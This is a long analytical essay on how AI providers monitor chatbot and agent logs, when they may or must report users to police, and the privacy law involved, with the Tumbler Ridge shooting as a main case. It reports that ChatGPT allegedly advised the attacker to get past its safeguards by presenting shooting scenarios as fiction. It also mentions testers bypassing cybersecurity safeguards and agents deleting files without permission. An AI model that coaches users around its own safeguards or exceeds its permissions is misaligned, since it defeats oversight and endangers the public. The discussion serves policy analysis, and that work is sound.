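The main weakness of answer scoring is that a dangerous user can receive a harmless answer. If someone says they plan to kill a person and the model urges them to seek help, the answer may look exemplary. A love letter written for a dating scam looks like any other love letter. Answer scoring is therefore better at detecting dangerous help from a model than at detecting dangerous users.

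### Testing on invented conversations

A provider needs to know what its classifiers miss, but reading a random sample of unflagged conversations is a poor way to find rare harms. In the worked example, the fast classifier misses 100 dangerous conversations out of almost 100 million, or about one in a million. Reviewers who read 10,000 unflagged conversations would invade the privacy of thousands of people for about a 1% chance of finding even one dangerous conversation.

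Synthetic data solves part of this problem. A language model can write thousands of messages that plan poisonings, in different styles, and engineers can count how many the classifier catches without reading any user's messages. Akpinar and colleagues built their training data this way, with 47,062 answers from several models. A person checked a selection of the automatic labels and agreed with 92.4% of those checked.

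But synthetic tests contain only what their designers thought of. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to look for false alarms in real conversations and found that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged requests for help with CVs, harmless programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. A test designer would probably not have thought to include the last of these. The Microsoft researchers left requests for fiction and role-play out of their synthetic data, although a misuse classifier is especially likely to make mistakes on such requests.

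Invented conversations also don't show how common a harm is. To estimate that, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, only from people who allowed their data to improve the models. It had a new model rewrite the last answer in each conversation and used software to label the results. The software labelled about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers as violating the company's harassment rules. OpenAI cautions that such labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. People who plan serious crimes might also be more likely to switch off data sharing, in which case the sample would understate the danger.

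A provider will probably need to test its classifier on both synthetic and real conversations. Synthetic conversations can show how many rare cases of misuse the classifier catches. A limited sample of real ones, preferably from users who have agreed to this use, can show how often it wrongly flags harmless conversations.

### What should happen after a false flag?

Wrongly flagging a conversation does less harm if few people read it. OpenAI sends conversations about planned violence to a small, specially trained team, so staff who deal with spam or fraud don't see them.

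A user needs to know about a measure to contest it. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic said it would tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request because of national security concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). OpenAI promises less. Its *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may notify" users of a measure and "may reassess" it after an appeal. That wording seems too weak for a European user who has lost an important account through an automated decision, because the GDPR gives such users a right to human intervention.

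Milder measures also do less harm when the provider is mistaken. When OpenAI blocks a prompt, it lets the user retry it on a less capable model. It can also limit an account's access to dangerous subjects without closing the account. A provider that is only 45% sure of misuse should prefer such measures to a ban, at least until a person has reviewed the case.

Many false flags lead to no action against the user. In the worked example, reviewers read and dismiss about 1,000 harmless conversations a day, and the users never find out. These users have no decision to appeal, and they aren't counted in figures about bans. Publishing the number of conversations that staff read and dismissed would be a simple way to make this visible.

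### Do the limits let dangerous users through?

Critics of strict limits can point to gaps in detection. A monitor that finds 80.6% of difficult cybersecurity cases misses almost one in five. Anthropic compared its classifiers with a language model's judgement and found that the classifiers had flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group about extremely violent and sexual novels and 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play. The chatbot may still have refused some of the unflagged requests, so a missed flag doesn't always mean the user got what they wanted.

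Determined users can also get around the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute found general methods for bypassing GPT-5.6's cybersecurity protections in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix them, but the institute expected to find more. Four private firms later tested GPT-6 Astra and found no bypasses serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Most of these failures have little to do with privacy, since the institute's testers got past software that was allowed to examine everything they typed.

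The shooting in British Columbia supports the same conclusion. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks*, a reprinted New York Times article, reports that OpenAI's software flagged the attacker's account months earlier. Staff investigated and the company banned her, but it did not tell the police because it saw no evidence of imminent planning. A different threshold for reporting might have changed that decision, but more scanning would not have.

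The objection is strongest when a single missed user could kill thousands of people. Proportionality allows for this, because a graver harm justifies a greater intrusion. A provider could set a lower threshold for review for biological weapons than for fraud, and accept that staff will read more harmless conversations about viruses. It could also block more answers. When the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards, the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed fewer of the harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%.

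Any single provider will miss some misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* observes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes uses several AI models. If a group plans a fraud with one chatbot and writes the messages with another, neither company sees the whole scheme, and reading more of its own users' conversations would help each company only a little. Sharing suspicions would help more, but any false accusation would then spread to several companies.

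### Does scanning make people guarded?

The opposite objection is that people change what they write when they know software is checking it, even if no human reads it. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the EU Court of Justice found that storing everyone's traffic data was likely to make people feel constantly watched. King and colleagues cite research that counts unwanted observation as a privacy harm in itself, even if the data is never misused.

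Some evidence suggests that surveillance changes behaviour. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that fewer people read Wikipedia articles related to terrorism after the Snowden revelations in June 2013. Those readers were worried about governments, so the finding may apply only partly to monitoring by a chatbot provider.

Reactions to chatbot monitoring suggest similar unease. When OpenAI disclosed that staff review some conversations and may contact the police, Futurism asked how reviewers would judge a user's tone, and what would stop someone from impersonating an enemy and typing threats to get armed police sent to the enemy's home. Tamkin and colleagues themselves warn that users might find a system like Clio invasive and lose trust in the company running it.

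People still confide a great deal in chatbots, as the New York Times article notes, but this doesn't prove that scanning is harmless. Some of these users may not know about the scanning, and those who kept quiet don't appear in the data.

Monitoring that keeps users silent could also make the public less safe. Someone with violent thoughts who fears a police visit may not ask a chatbot for help, and then neither the model nor a reviewer can intervene. A provider can reduce that fear by searching for fewer things and saying clearly what they are. A user who knows that the provider looks for planned attacks but ignores drug use, affairs and dark fiction has less reason to hold back than one who has read only that it "may monitor" conversations. The provider cannot remove the fear entirely while it can read the conversations, so some engineers want to process them in a sealed system instead.

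## When may a provider report a user to the police, and when must it?

A provider may usually tell the police about a user who seems about to hurt someone, but it seldom has to. American, European and Canadian law all permit such reports, under somewhat different conditions. The strongest duties to report concern child sexual abuse in the United States and threats to life in the EU, though it is unclear whether the EU duty covers chatbots. In most other cases the company decides whether to report. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a young woman in British Columbia because of her conversations with ChatGPT but decided not to tell the police, and eight months later she killed eight people.

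### When American law permits a report

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) generally forbids providers from disclosing the contents of users' messages, but section 2702(b)(8) makes an exception for emergencies. A provider may disclose contents to a "governmental entity" if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay, even if that belief turns out to be wrong.

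The 2001 version of this exception required a reasonable belief in an immediate danger. Congress dropped "reasonably" and "immediate" in 2002. A provider that reports only imminent attacks therefore applies a stricter test than the statute does, although the words "without delay" still imply some urgency.

The exception also covers only disclosures to a governmental entity, which the Act defines as an agency of the United States, a state or a local government. This excludes the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). If the Act covers chatbots, an American provider that wants to send a Canadian user's messages to Canadian police would have to go through an agency such as the FBI or find another exception. It also could not use this exception to show the messages to the intended victim or the user's parents.

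Another exception lets a provider give the police messages that seem to concern a crime, but only if it came across them inadvertently. A provider can hardly claim it came across messages inadvertently when they were found by a classifier it runs to detect planned violence.

Consent avoids some of these limits. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a feature that would let adults name a trusted contact for the company to notify. The company already notifies some parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's if reviewers see signs of acute distress. OpenAI cited users' privacy as its reason for not automatically reporting self-harm alone to the police, according to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*.

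### When European and Canadian law permit one

Under Recital 50 of the GDPR, a company has a legitimate interest in telling the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases. The *Meta* judgment probably does not prevent this, because a provider that reports an attack it found while protecting its own service is not collecting data for the police. If someone's life is in concrete danger, the provider can also rely on the vital-interests ground.

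Sensitive data again complicate reporting, because a user who makes threats has often also told the chatbot about an illness. Section 24 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets companies use data for a new purpose if this is necessary to avert a threat to public security or prosecute a crime. For health data, it also requires that one of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR apply. A cautious provider would report the threat and the user's identity, but leave out any diagnosis unrelated to the danger.

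Canada's federal privacy law for companies, PIPEDA, generally requires consent for disclosure, with two relevant exceptions. A company may on its own initiative give information to a government institution if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a breach of the law, including one about to happen. It may also disclose information to anyone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The company could therefore warn the intended victim, which the American exception does not allow. After an emergency disclosure, the company must promptly notify the user in writing if the user is alive.

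Neither exception requires the provider to be certain. The exception for breaches of the law still requires a link to an offence, and describing a violent scene to a chatbot is not normally an offence. Canadian regulators have investigated ChatGPT, but their joint findings of May 2026 do not settle how these exceptions apply. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, Dufresne (2026) criticised the breadth of OpenAI's training data, its approach to consent and the inaccuracy of some answers, but did not mention police referral.

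### When a provider must report

American law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, child sex trafficking and enticement of minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they have actual knowledge of it. Since 2024, a large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure. Reporting is optional if such an offence only seems planned or imminent.

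The same statute explicitly does not require a provider to monitor users or search for such material. One reason is that a company required to search might become an agent of the government. Without that requirement, companies have an incentive not to search, because searching can lead to a duty to report.

Large AI companies search anyway. OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with NCMEC between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. It made about 200 police referrals in the third quarter. The two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that OpenAI rarely uses its discretion to call the police.

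Under Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a hosting service that learns of information that raises suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned. The crime may have happened already, be under way or be likely to happen. If the host cannot tell which country is concerned, it can inform Europol or the authorities where it is established.

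"Suspicion" is a lower threshold than the imminent and credible risk that OpenAI looks for, so a provider covered by Article 18 might have to report cases that it now dismisses. The duty would not cover an ordinary dating scam, which threatens only the victim's money. Article 18 does not require providers to search for offences, and its recital says the DSA provides no legal basis for profiling users to find them. The main uncertainty is whether a private chat with a model counts as "hosting". A conversation that a user publishes through a shared link is a much clearer case of hosting.

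Some countries also impose a reporting duty on everyone. Under section 138 of the German Criminal Code, a person who receives credible information about a planned murder in time to prevent it, and tells neither the authorities nor the intended victim, risks up to five years in prison. Article 434-1 of the French Penal Code punishes a similar failure with up to three years. The wording of both laws fits an employee who reads a believable plan to kill, although neither mentions chatbots or companies. They would be much harder to apply to a reviewer in California than to one in Munich.

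Laws written for chatbots have so far focused on suicide. New York's law on AI companions and California's SB 243, both in force since the winter of 2025–26, require operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to refer them to crisis services. Neither law requires operators to tell the police about a user who threatens someone else.

The strongest calls for such a duty come from Canada. In February 2026 the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. That month Owen and Hayes urged ministers to bring chatbots under a planned online harms law in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, later asked Ottawa to amend the Criminal Code so that someone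 is accountable for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff then reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter from its vice-president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

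The Peak, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that Van Rootselaar had described several scenarios involving gun violence. Some employees thought these showed an intention to commit real violence, and several urged senior leaders to alert the police. British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that the review team recommended a referral to the RCMP and that the leadership refused. No court has tested that allegation.

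Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users failed to detect. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself.

OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting, as already scheduled, and did not mention the account. A day later it asked them for a contact at the RCMP, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and gave it to the police.

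In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun to refine its criteria with outside experts "several months ago" and had made them more flexible. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. She wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and regular checks of the software's thresholds.

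The date of the change matters because, if OpenAI loosened its criteria before the shooting, it could have reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence and found this one. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect but received no answer.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon asked OpenAI to reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year to the RCMP, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). The request is understandable, but it fits American law badly. A provider can hardly argue that a ten-month-old message requires disclosure "without delay" unless something else suggests that the danger continues. Most of the flagged messages may well be false alarms, too.

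### The lawsuits, and why OpenAI withheld the chats

The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026) reported that seven families of people killed or injured in the shooting had sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for negligence. Others later sued too. In September 2026 British Columbia filed its own suit in the federal court in San Francisco. The province argues that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the attack, and that OpenAI had advertised protections it did not enforce. Altman had apologised to the town in the spring for not alerting the police, but his apology does not establish that OpenAI had a legal duty to alert them.

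OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company said the case involves the province's police, mental health care, gun rules and schools. Sharma replied that OpenAI's decision not to report was made in the United States.

The province had also asked OpenAI for the conversations, and OpenAI refused. Sharma did not give the company's reason when she announced the lawsuit, and told reporters that everyone should be asking why. OpenAI later gave legal reasons when it tried to keep the chat logs sealed in the California cases, citing British Columbia's privacy law, the RCMP's continuing investigation and the SCA.

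Judge Corley rejected all of them on 3 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She called the reference to privacy law vague and noted that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. The RCMP had not asked for secrecy, and the province opposed it. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the SCA applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the release of the logs on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons or explosives.

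The judge decided only that OpenAI had not proved that the SCA applied, not that the Act can never cover a chatbot, and other judges need not follow her. Pell, Salgado and Pfefferkorn have all argued in detail that it does cover prompts. If her view prevailed, the federal ban on disclosure would not bind American providers, and they could send a conversation straight to the RCMP without needing the emergency exception. The duty to report child abuse material might not bind them either, because the statute that imposes it borrows the SCA's two categories of provider.

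In a separate dispute, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and ChatGPT's interactions with Van Rootselaar. The company did not comply, according to La Presse Canadienne's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order.

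The commissioner's office says it is investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in its answers, and whether this was appropriate given that answers can influence behaviour. The investigation may therefore reveal little about the decision not to call the police. OpenAI cited the province's privacy law in California while resisting the province's privacy regulator. Although awkward, the two positions are compatible, because a law may protect a user's data from the public and still limit what a regulator can demand.

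### An arrest in Florida

Seven months after the shooting, Anthropic faced a similar choice and reported a user to the police. On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly told Claude that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. The next night she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that software flagged the messages and reviewers considered them serious enough to alert the police. Officers arrested her at home without incident.

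She told them she uses Claude like a diary. Prosecutors charged her with making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. The public account comes from the arrest report, and Anthropic had not confirmed it when Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) appeared on 5 October. Hers was at least the third such conversation to reach the police since August, according to a *Tom's Hardware* headline linked in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

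These messages named a target, a weapon and a time, which is about as clear as a reviewer can expect. They would have met almost any threshold, including the one OpenAI applied in June 2025. But they were poor evidence of what the woman intended to do, because people write things in a diary that they would never carry out. The arrest does not show whether she would have acted.

The Florida statute behind the charge covers threats that someone sends or posts in a way that another person may view. The woman could argue that she was writing only to a machine. The prosecution could answer that Anthropic's reviewers may read flagged chats. On that reading, the company's monitoring would help turn a private outburst into a crime. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment requires proof that a speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others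 would see the words as threatening violence. Someone who believed that nobody would read the words may not have disregarded that risk.

OpenAI's report about the man in Florida who threatened his former girlfriend looks more clearly justified, because he pleaded guilty. In Tumbler Ridge the signs were apparently less specific, but the danger was real. If the threshold requires a target, a weapon and a time, providers are more likely to report people who state their plans openly, who are not necessarily the most dangerous.

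### The case for a duty to warn

Supporters of a duty to report often draw an analogy with therapists. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. He informed the campus police, who briefly detained the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the student killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

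The analogy has some force because a provider, like a therapist, may be the only one who knows of a plan, and both learn of such plans because people speak to them openly. OpenAI already has trained reviewers and consults mental health experts, so it can't easily claim to be unable to judge such cases. A legal duty would also leave less of the decision to executives, who may worry about bad publicity whether or not they report.

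But American law does not generally require people to protect others from a third party. Tarasoff's family won because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist meets the patient, takes a history and can ask questions, while a provider has a paragraph of text from one of hundreds of millions of users it has never seen. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

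It is also doubtful that the therapist's duty would have covered Tumbler Ridge. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the state's Supreme Court found no duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood without saying which one. If Van Rootselaar described gun violence in June 2025 without naming anyone, even a Californian therapist might have had no duty to act.

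Canadian law may be more open to such a case. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a psychiatrist learned that an accused man planned to kill sex workers in one part of Vancouver. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed disclosure despite legal privilege because the danger was clear, serious and imminent, and it accepted that a threat to an identifiable group was enough. The pupils of one school could be such a group. The ruling permits disclosure but does not clearly require it.

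### The case against

A broad duty to report would probably produce too many reports, because a provider that misses an attacker faces lawsuits and public outrage, while the harm from a mistaken report falls almost entirely on the user. In the worked example with invented numbers, forwarding every flag that passed both classifiers would send the police about 1,000 harmless conversations a day, and officers would soon stop taking the reports seriously.

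Reviewers also cannot reliably tell fact from fiction. Violent fiction is usually harmless, but *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. If that is right, a fictional label is weak evidence that a conversation is harmless. Reviewers would flag many novelists if they treated all such writing as suspicious, but attackers could easily disguise their plans as fiction if reviewers ignored it.

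People may also say less if they fear being reported. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists in American states had raised homicides by about 5%. Patients may have hidden their violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided treating such patients. His estimate depends on comparing states that may have differed in other ways, and talking to a chatbot is not therapy. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that more reporting always reduces deaths.

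What happens after a report depends heavily on the local police. One force may send a social worker, another may send armed officers, and prosecutors may charge the user with a felony. In an authoritarian country, a duty to report threats against officials could expose dissidents. Even a well-judged report may achieve little. In the *Tarasoff* case, the campus police knew about the student and released him. So the families and British Columbia will probably have to show what the RCMP could lawfully have done in June 2025, eight months before the attack, with conversations that may not have amounted to a crime.

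These objections are strong against a duty to report every suspicion, or one that punishes a company for everything its software missed, but weaker against a duty that begins only when a trained reviewer has concluded that a serious attack is likely. Legislators could protect good-faith decisions from lawsuits, so that companies would have less reason to report doubtful cases. They could also require companies to publish how many reports they make and how many the police find baseless. Such a duty might not have changed the outcome at Tumbler Ridge, but if British Columbia's allegation about the review team is true, OpenAI's leadership could not simply have overruled the team.

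## What changes when the monitored system is an agent that handles other people's messages?

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as an email account, a calendar or a company's files. Anyone who monitors an agent that reads a mailbox also sees messages from people who never used the agent or agreed to the monitoring. In Europe this can still be lawful, because the owner of the mailbox was entitled to read those messages and may usually show them to others. But the correspondents have data protection rights, and so do employees whose agents are monitored by their employer. In California and other states that require consent from all parties, the main legal risk falls on an outside company that examines messages as they arrive.

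### What an agent's log contains

A chatbot's log consists mostly of prompts and answers. An agent's log also lists each tool call (a request to another program, for instance to search a mailbox). It may include the files and messages the agent opened, the messages it sent, and the reasoning it wrote while working out what to do next. Someone checking for harmful behaviour needs much of this, because the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on what led to it.

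A short instruction can bring a lot of writing by other people into the log. If a user asks an agent to find out when Maria is free, the agent may search for her name and open a thread about her divorce.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies for the EU, published *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* on 4 December 2026. The statement warns that people who write to someone who uses an agent probably don't know that the agent exists or that it may process their data. After the regulator intervened, several companies dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents extracted.

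The statement is about training and doesn't mention safety monitoring, which has a narrower purpose and may be easier to justify. But a provider that uses flagged transcripts to improve its misuse classifiers is also training an AI model, and if the transcripts contain private emails, the regulator's objection seems to apply.

### Who owes secrecy to the sender?

A mail service is bound by telecommunications secrecy because it carries messages for other people. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that this secrecy still protects emails on a provider's server after the recipient has read them, because the recipient does not control the server. The service may still give an agent access to the mailbox if the account holder asks it to. An analysis of automatic forwarding by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's telecommunications regulator, supports this. The original sender chooses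 the first recipient, who then becomes the sender of a second message and chooses who receives it. A user who connects an agent is arguably doing much the same.

The position is different if the mail service itself supplies the agent, because the same company then carries the message and examines the log. Under the ePrivacy Directive, it needs the consent of the users concerned, and the sender has not consented. A similar problem arose in the United States in 2013, when people who did not use Gmail sued Google over its automated scanning of emails they had sent to Gmail users. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss their wiretap claims and did not accept that they had consented simply by writing to a Gmail address.

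German law also imposes a duty of secrecy on those who help a telecommunications company provide its service. An AI company whose model runs inside a webmail product may therefore have this duty, although this is only an inference from the statute's wording. An AI company whose agent logs in on the user's behalf is working for the recipient and probably has no such duty.

A private person who lets an agent sort their family's email is usually exempt from the GDPR, which does not cover purely personal activities. The exemption does not cover the companies that supply the agent or a business that deploys one. A business that deploys an agent is the controller for the correspondents' data.

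### One email under three legal systems

Suppose a small design firm lets an agent answer routine email. A client writes that she has to delay a project because her husband is having heart surgery, and asks the firm to send her refund to a new bank account. The agent drafts a reply, opens her invoice and changes the account number. Because a sudden change of bank details is a common sign of fraud, a monitor flags the transcript, and a person reads it.

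Under EU law, the firm does not breach the confidentiality of communications by examining the message, because the mail service has already delivered it to the right recipient. The GDPR governs the remaining questions. The firm has a strong interest in not paying a fraudster, and if the reviewer is an employee who handles client email anyway, the review adds little intrusion. A reviewer at the AI provider is a stranger to the client, so that review needs stronger reasons. It also involves sensitive data, since the email describes the health of a man who has not written to anyone.

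The firm must tell the client how it uses the data she supplies. In principle it must also inform the husband, because it obtained his data from someone else, but Article 14 makes an exception if informing him would take disproportionate effort. The exception would probably apply here, because the firm would have to write to a man in hospital to tell him that a fraud check mentioned his operation.

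The result for the design firm is the same under German law. A law firm or tax adviser also has a duty of professional secrecy under section 203 of the Criminal Code. Since 2017, that section has allowed these professionals to reveal clients' secrets to outside service providers as far as is necessary to use their services, but they must bind the providers to secrecy. Using an agent may meet the necessity test, but it is much harder to argue that the AI provider's safety team needs to read a client's email for the provider's own purposes.

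The firm is a party to the correspondence, so its consent is enough under federal law. In California, it also matters who runs the monitor and when it reads the message. The client could argue under section 631 of the state's Invasion of Privacy Act that the AI provider is a third party that read her message in transit without her consent. If the agent opened the email an hour after it arrived, the provider can answer that the message was already in storage.

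That answer is weaker if the agent receives every message as it reaches the server. In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), a tax official had secretly set his supervisor's email program to forward him a copy of everything she received. He argued that he had not intercepted anything in transit, but the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld his wiretapping conviction because the server copied the messages as they arrived. The design firm, unlike the supervisor, has given permission, but in California the client's consent matters too.

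A telephone call would be riskier for the firm. Section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and it applies to participants as well as outsiders. The judge in the Gmail case dismissed the claim under this section, partly because people know that an email leaves a record that the recipient can easily pass on. Callers have less reason to expect a record. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare, a medical group in San Diego, alleging that an AI note-taking tool had secretly recorded conversations with doctors and that its notes wrongly stated that patients had consented. If the client had telephoned and the agent had recorded the call, the firm would have needed her consent even if the purpose was to prevent fraud.

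### What *Bărbulescu* requires of an employer

An agent's log also records what employees asked for, when they asked and how often they corrected the result. The leading European case on monitoring employees concerns a Romanian employee who opened a Yahoo Messenger account, on his employer's instructions, to answer customers' enquiries.

*Bărbulescu v. Romania* concerned an employee whose company banned all personal use of its equipment. For just over a week in July 2007, the company recorded his messages in real time. When he said he had used his messaging account only for work, the company presented him with a 45-page transcript of conversations with his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate, and later dismissed him. The Romanian courts upheld the dismissal, as did a chamber of the European Court of Human Rights in January 2016. The Grand Chamber reversed the chamber's decision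 in September 2017. According to kliemt.blog, a German employment-law site, this was the first case in which the Court considered a private employer's monitoring of electronic communications.

The judges doubted whether the employee could reasonably expect privacy after such a strict ban, but held that an employer's instructions "cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They set out six factors that national courts should consider.

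| Factor in *Bărbulescu* | What it could mean for an agent's log |
|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | Staff know before they use the agent that the company records its work and that a person may read the record |
| Extent of the monitoring | A list of tool calls intrudes less than the text of messages, and two reviewers less than a whole department |
| Legitimate reasons | The company can name a real risk, and has stronger reasons for reading content than for counting messages |
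| Less intrusive methods | The company has considered whether it could find the problem without opening the full text |
| Consequences for the employee | The company uses the log for its stated purpose, and does not dismiss someone over a private remark |
| Safeguards | Nobody can open the content unless the employee knew in advance that this might happen |

Employees must also be able to ask a court whether the monitoring met these standards. States have considerable freedom in how they apply the factors, and the ruling does not forbid employers from reading messages.

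Many companies would find the third factor the hardest to satisfy. A Romanian court had mentioned possible damage to the company's computers, liability for illegal activity online and the loss of trade secrets. The Strasbourg judges called these risks theoretical because nothing suggested that the employee had exposed the company to them. An AI developer that monitors its own staff's agents would have a stronger justification if those agents had already deleted files without permission or sent data to the wrong place. It can also say that it mainly distrusts the agent, not the employee.

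That second argument fails if managers start to use the log to assess staff. In 2017 Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer could not use software to record a web developer's every keystroke and take regular screenshots without a concrete suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty. The court refused to let the employer use the evidence. An agent's log can be almost as detailed as a keystroke record, so a company that monitors agents without suspecting anyone should keep the results out of performance reviews.

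According to the survey of national laws in *Bărbulescu*, German and Portuguese employers must stop reading once they establish that a message is private. A human reader can stop after the first line, but an agent may open the whole message and copy it into the log before anyone has decided whether it is private, so the company needs a way to remove it afterwards.

The court said little about the fiancée and the brother, whose words made up part of the transcript, because only the employee had complained. An employer can notify its staff of its monitoring policy, but the people who write to them usually won't know about it.

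### Does telecommunications secrecy bind a German employer?

German lawyers have argued for years about whether an employer that lets staff use its email system privately becomes a telecommunications provider. If it does, it owes its staff the same strict secrecy as an email company and faces the same criminal penalties under section 206 of the Criminal Code. Safety review of an agent that reads staff email would then be very difficult.

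The dispute goes back to a 2005 decision in which the Higher Regional Court in Karlsruhe held that blocking or deleting emails without the recipients' consent could violate section 206. The court suggested that employers who allow private email might have similar duties. In 2016 Germany's data protection authorities jointly took the view that telecommunications secrecy bound such employers.

Several lower courts disagreed. In the same year, the regional labour court for Berlin and Brandenburg reasoned that employees are not outside customers of their employer, so the employer does not offer them a telecommunications service. A court in Erfurt added in 2021 that an employer is itself a customer of a telecommunications company and merely passes the service on to its staff. Germany's highest courts for civil, criminal and labour cases had not settled the point when the statute now called the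 TDDDG replaced the old rule in December 2021.

The authorities have since changed their position. Wortberg, in *LDI NRW* (2024), reports that the data protection authority of North Rhine-Westphalia no longer considers employers bound, even if they allow or tolerate private use, because employers do not intend to act as telecommunications providers towards their staff. The federal data protection commissioner agrees. The Bundesnetzagentur reached the same result in its 2025 guidance for a different reason. It regards an email account as a work tool supplied by the employer, not as a separate economic activity, even when staff also use it privately.

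This is probably the better view, but some risk remains. The new statute also covers those who help provide a telecommunications service, and some lawyers think this includes an employer that runs its own mail server. Wortberg notes that the North Rhine-Westphalian authority did not discuss that argument and that its opinion is not binding. A criminal court could still decide differently.

According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a company that provides a communications service to other companies in its group is generally providing a telecommunications service, because the law treats those companies as third parties. Suppose an American AI developer runs the email system for its German subsidiary and monitors the agents that read the email. The subsidiary, as the employer, is probably not bound by telecommunications secrecy, but the parent may be. Letting the subsidiary run both the mail server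 and the monitor would reduce this risk.

Even where telecommunications secrecy does not apply, the employer needs a legal basis under the GDPR and must tell staff what it records. Wortberg advises companies to open an employee's mailbox only for a specific reason, such as a security incident, to have two people present, and to inform the employee. The same procedure would suit a flagged agent transcript, but a company with thousands of flags a week could hardly follow it for each one.

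### Works councils and Article 88

German employees can elect a works council to represent them to their employer. Under section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act, the council has a right to co-decide when the employer introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to monitor" as "capable of monitoring", so the right applies even if the employer only wants to watch the agent.

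If the employer and the works council cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides, so the council can't veto monitoring on its own. It can delay monitoring and influence who sees the log, what they may use it for and when they must inform an employee.

A Hamburg case shows a limit of this right. An employer let staff use ChatGPT in a web browser with their private accounts, and the works council tried to stop it. In January 2024 the local labour court rejected the council's request, partly because the employer could not see what employees typed. Possible monitoring by OpenAI did not count, since the employer had no access to the results. A company that keeps its own logs of agents can't argue that it lacks such access.

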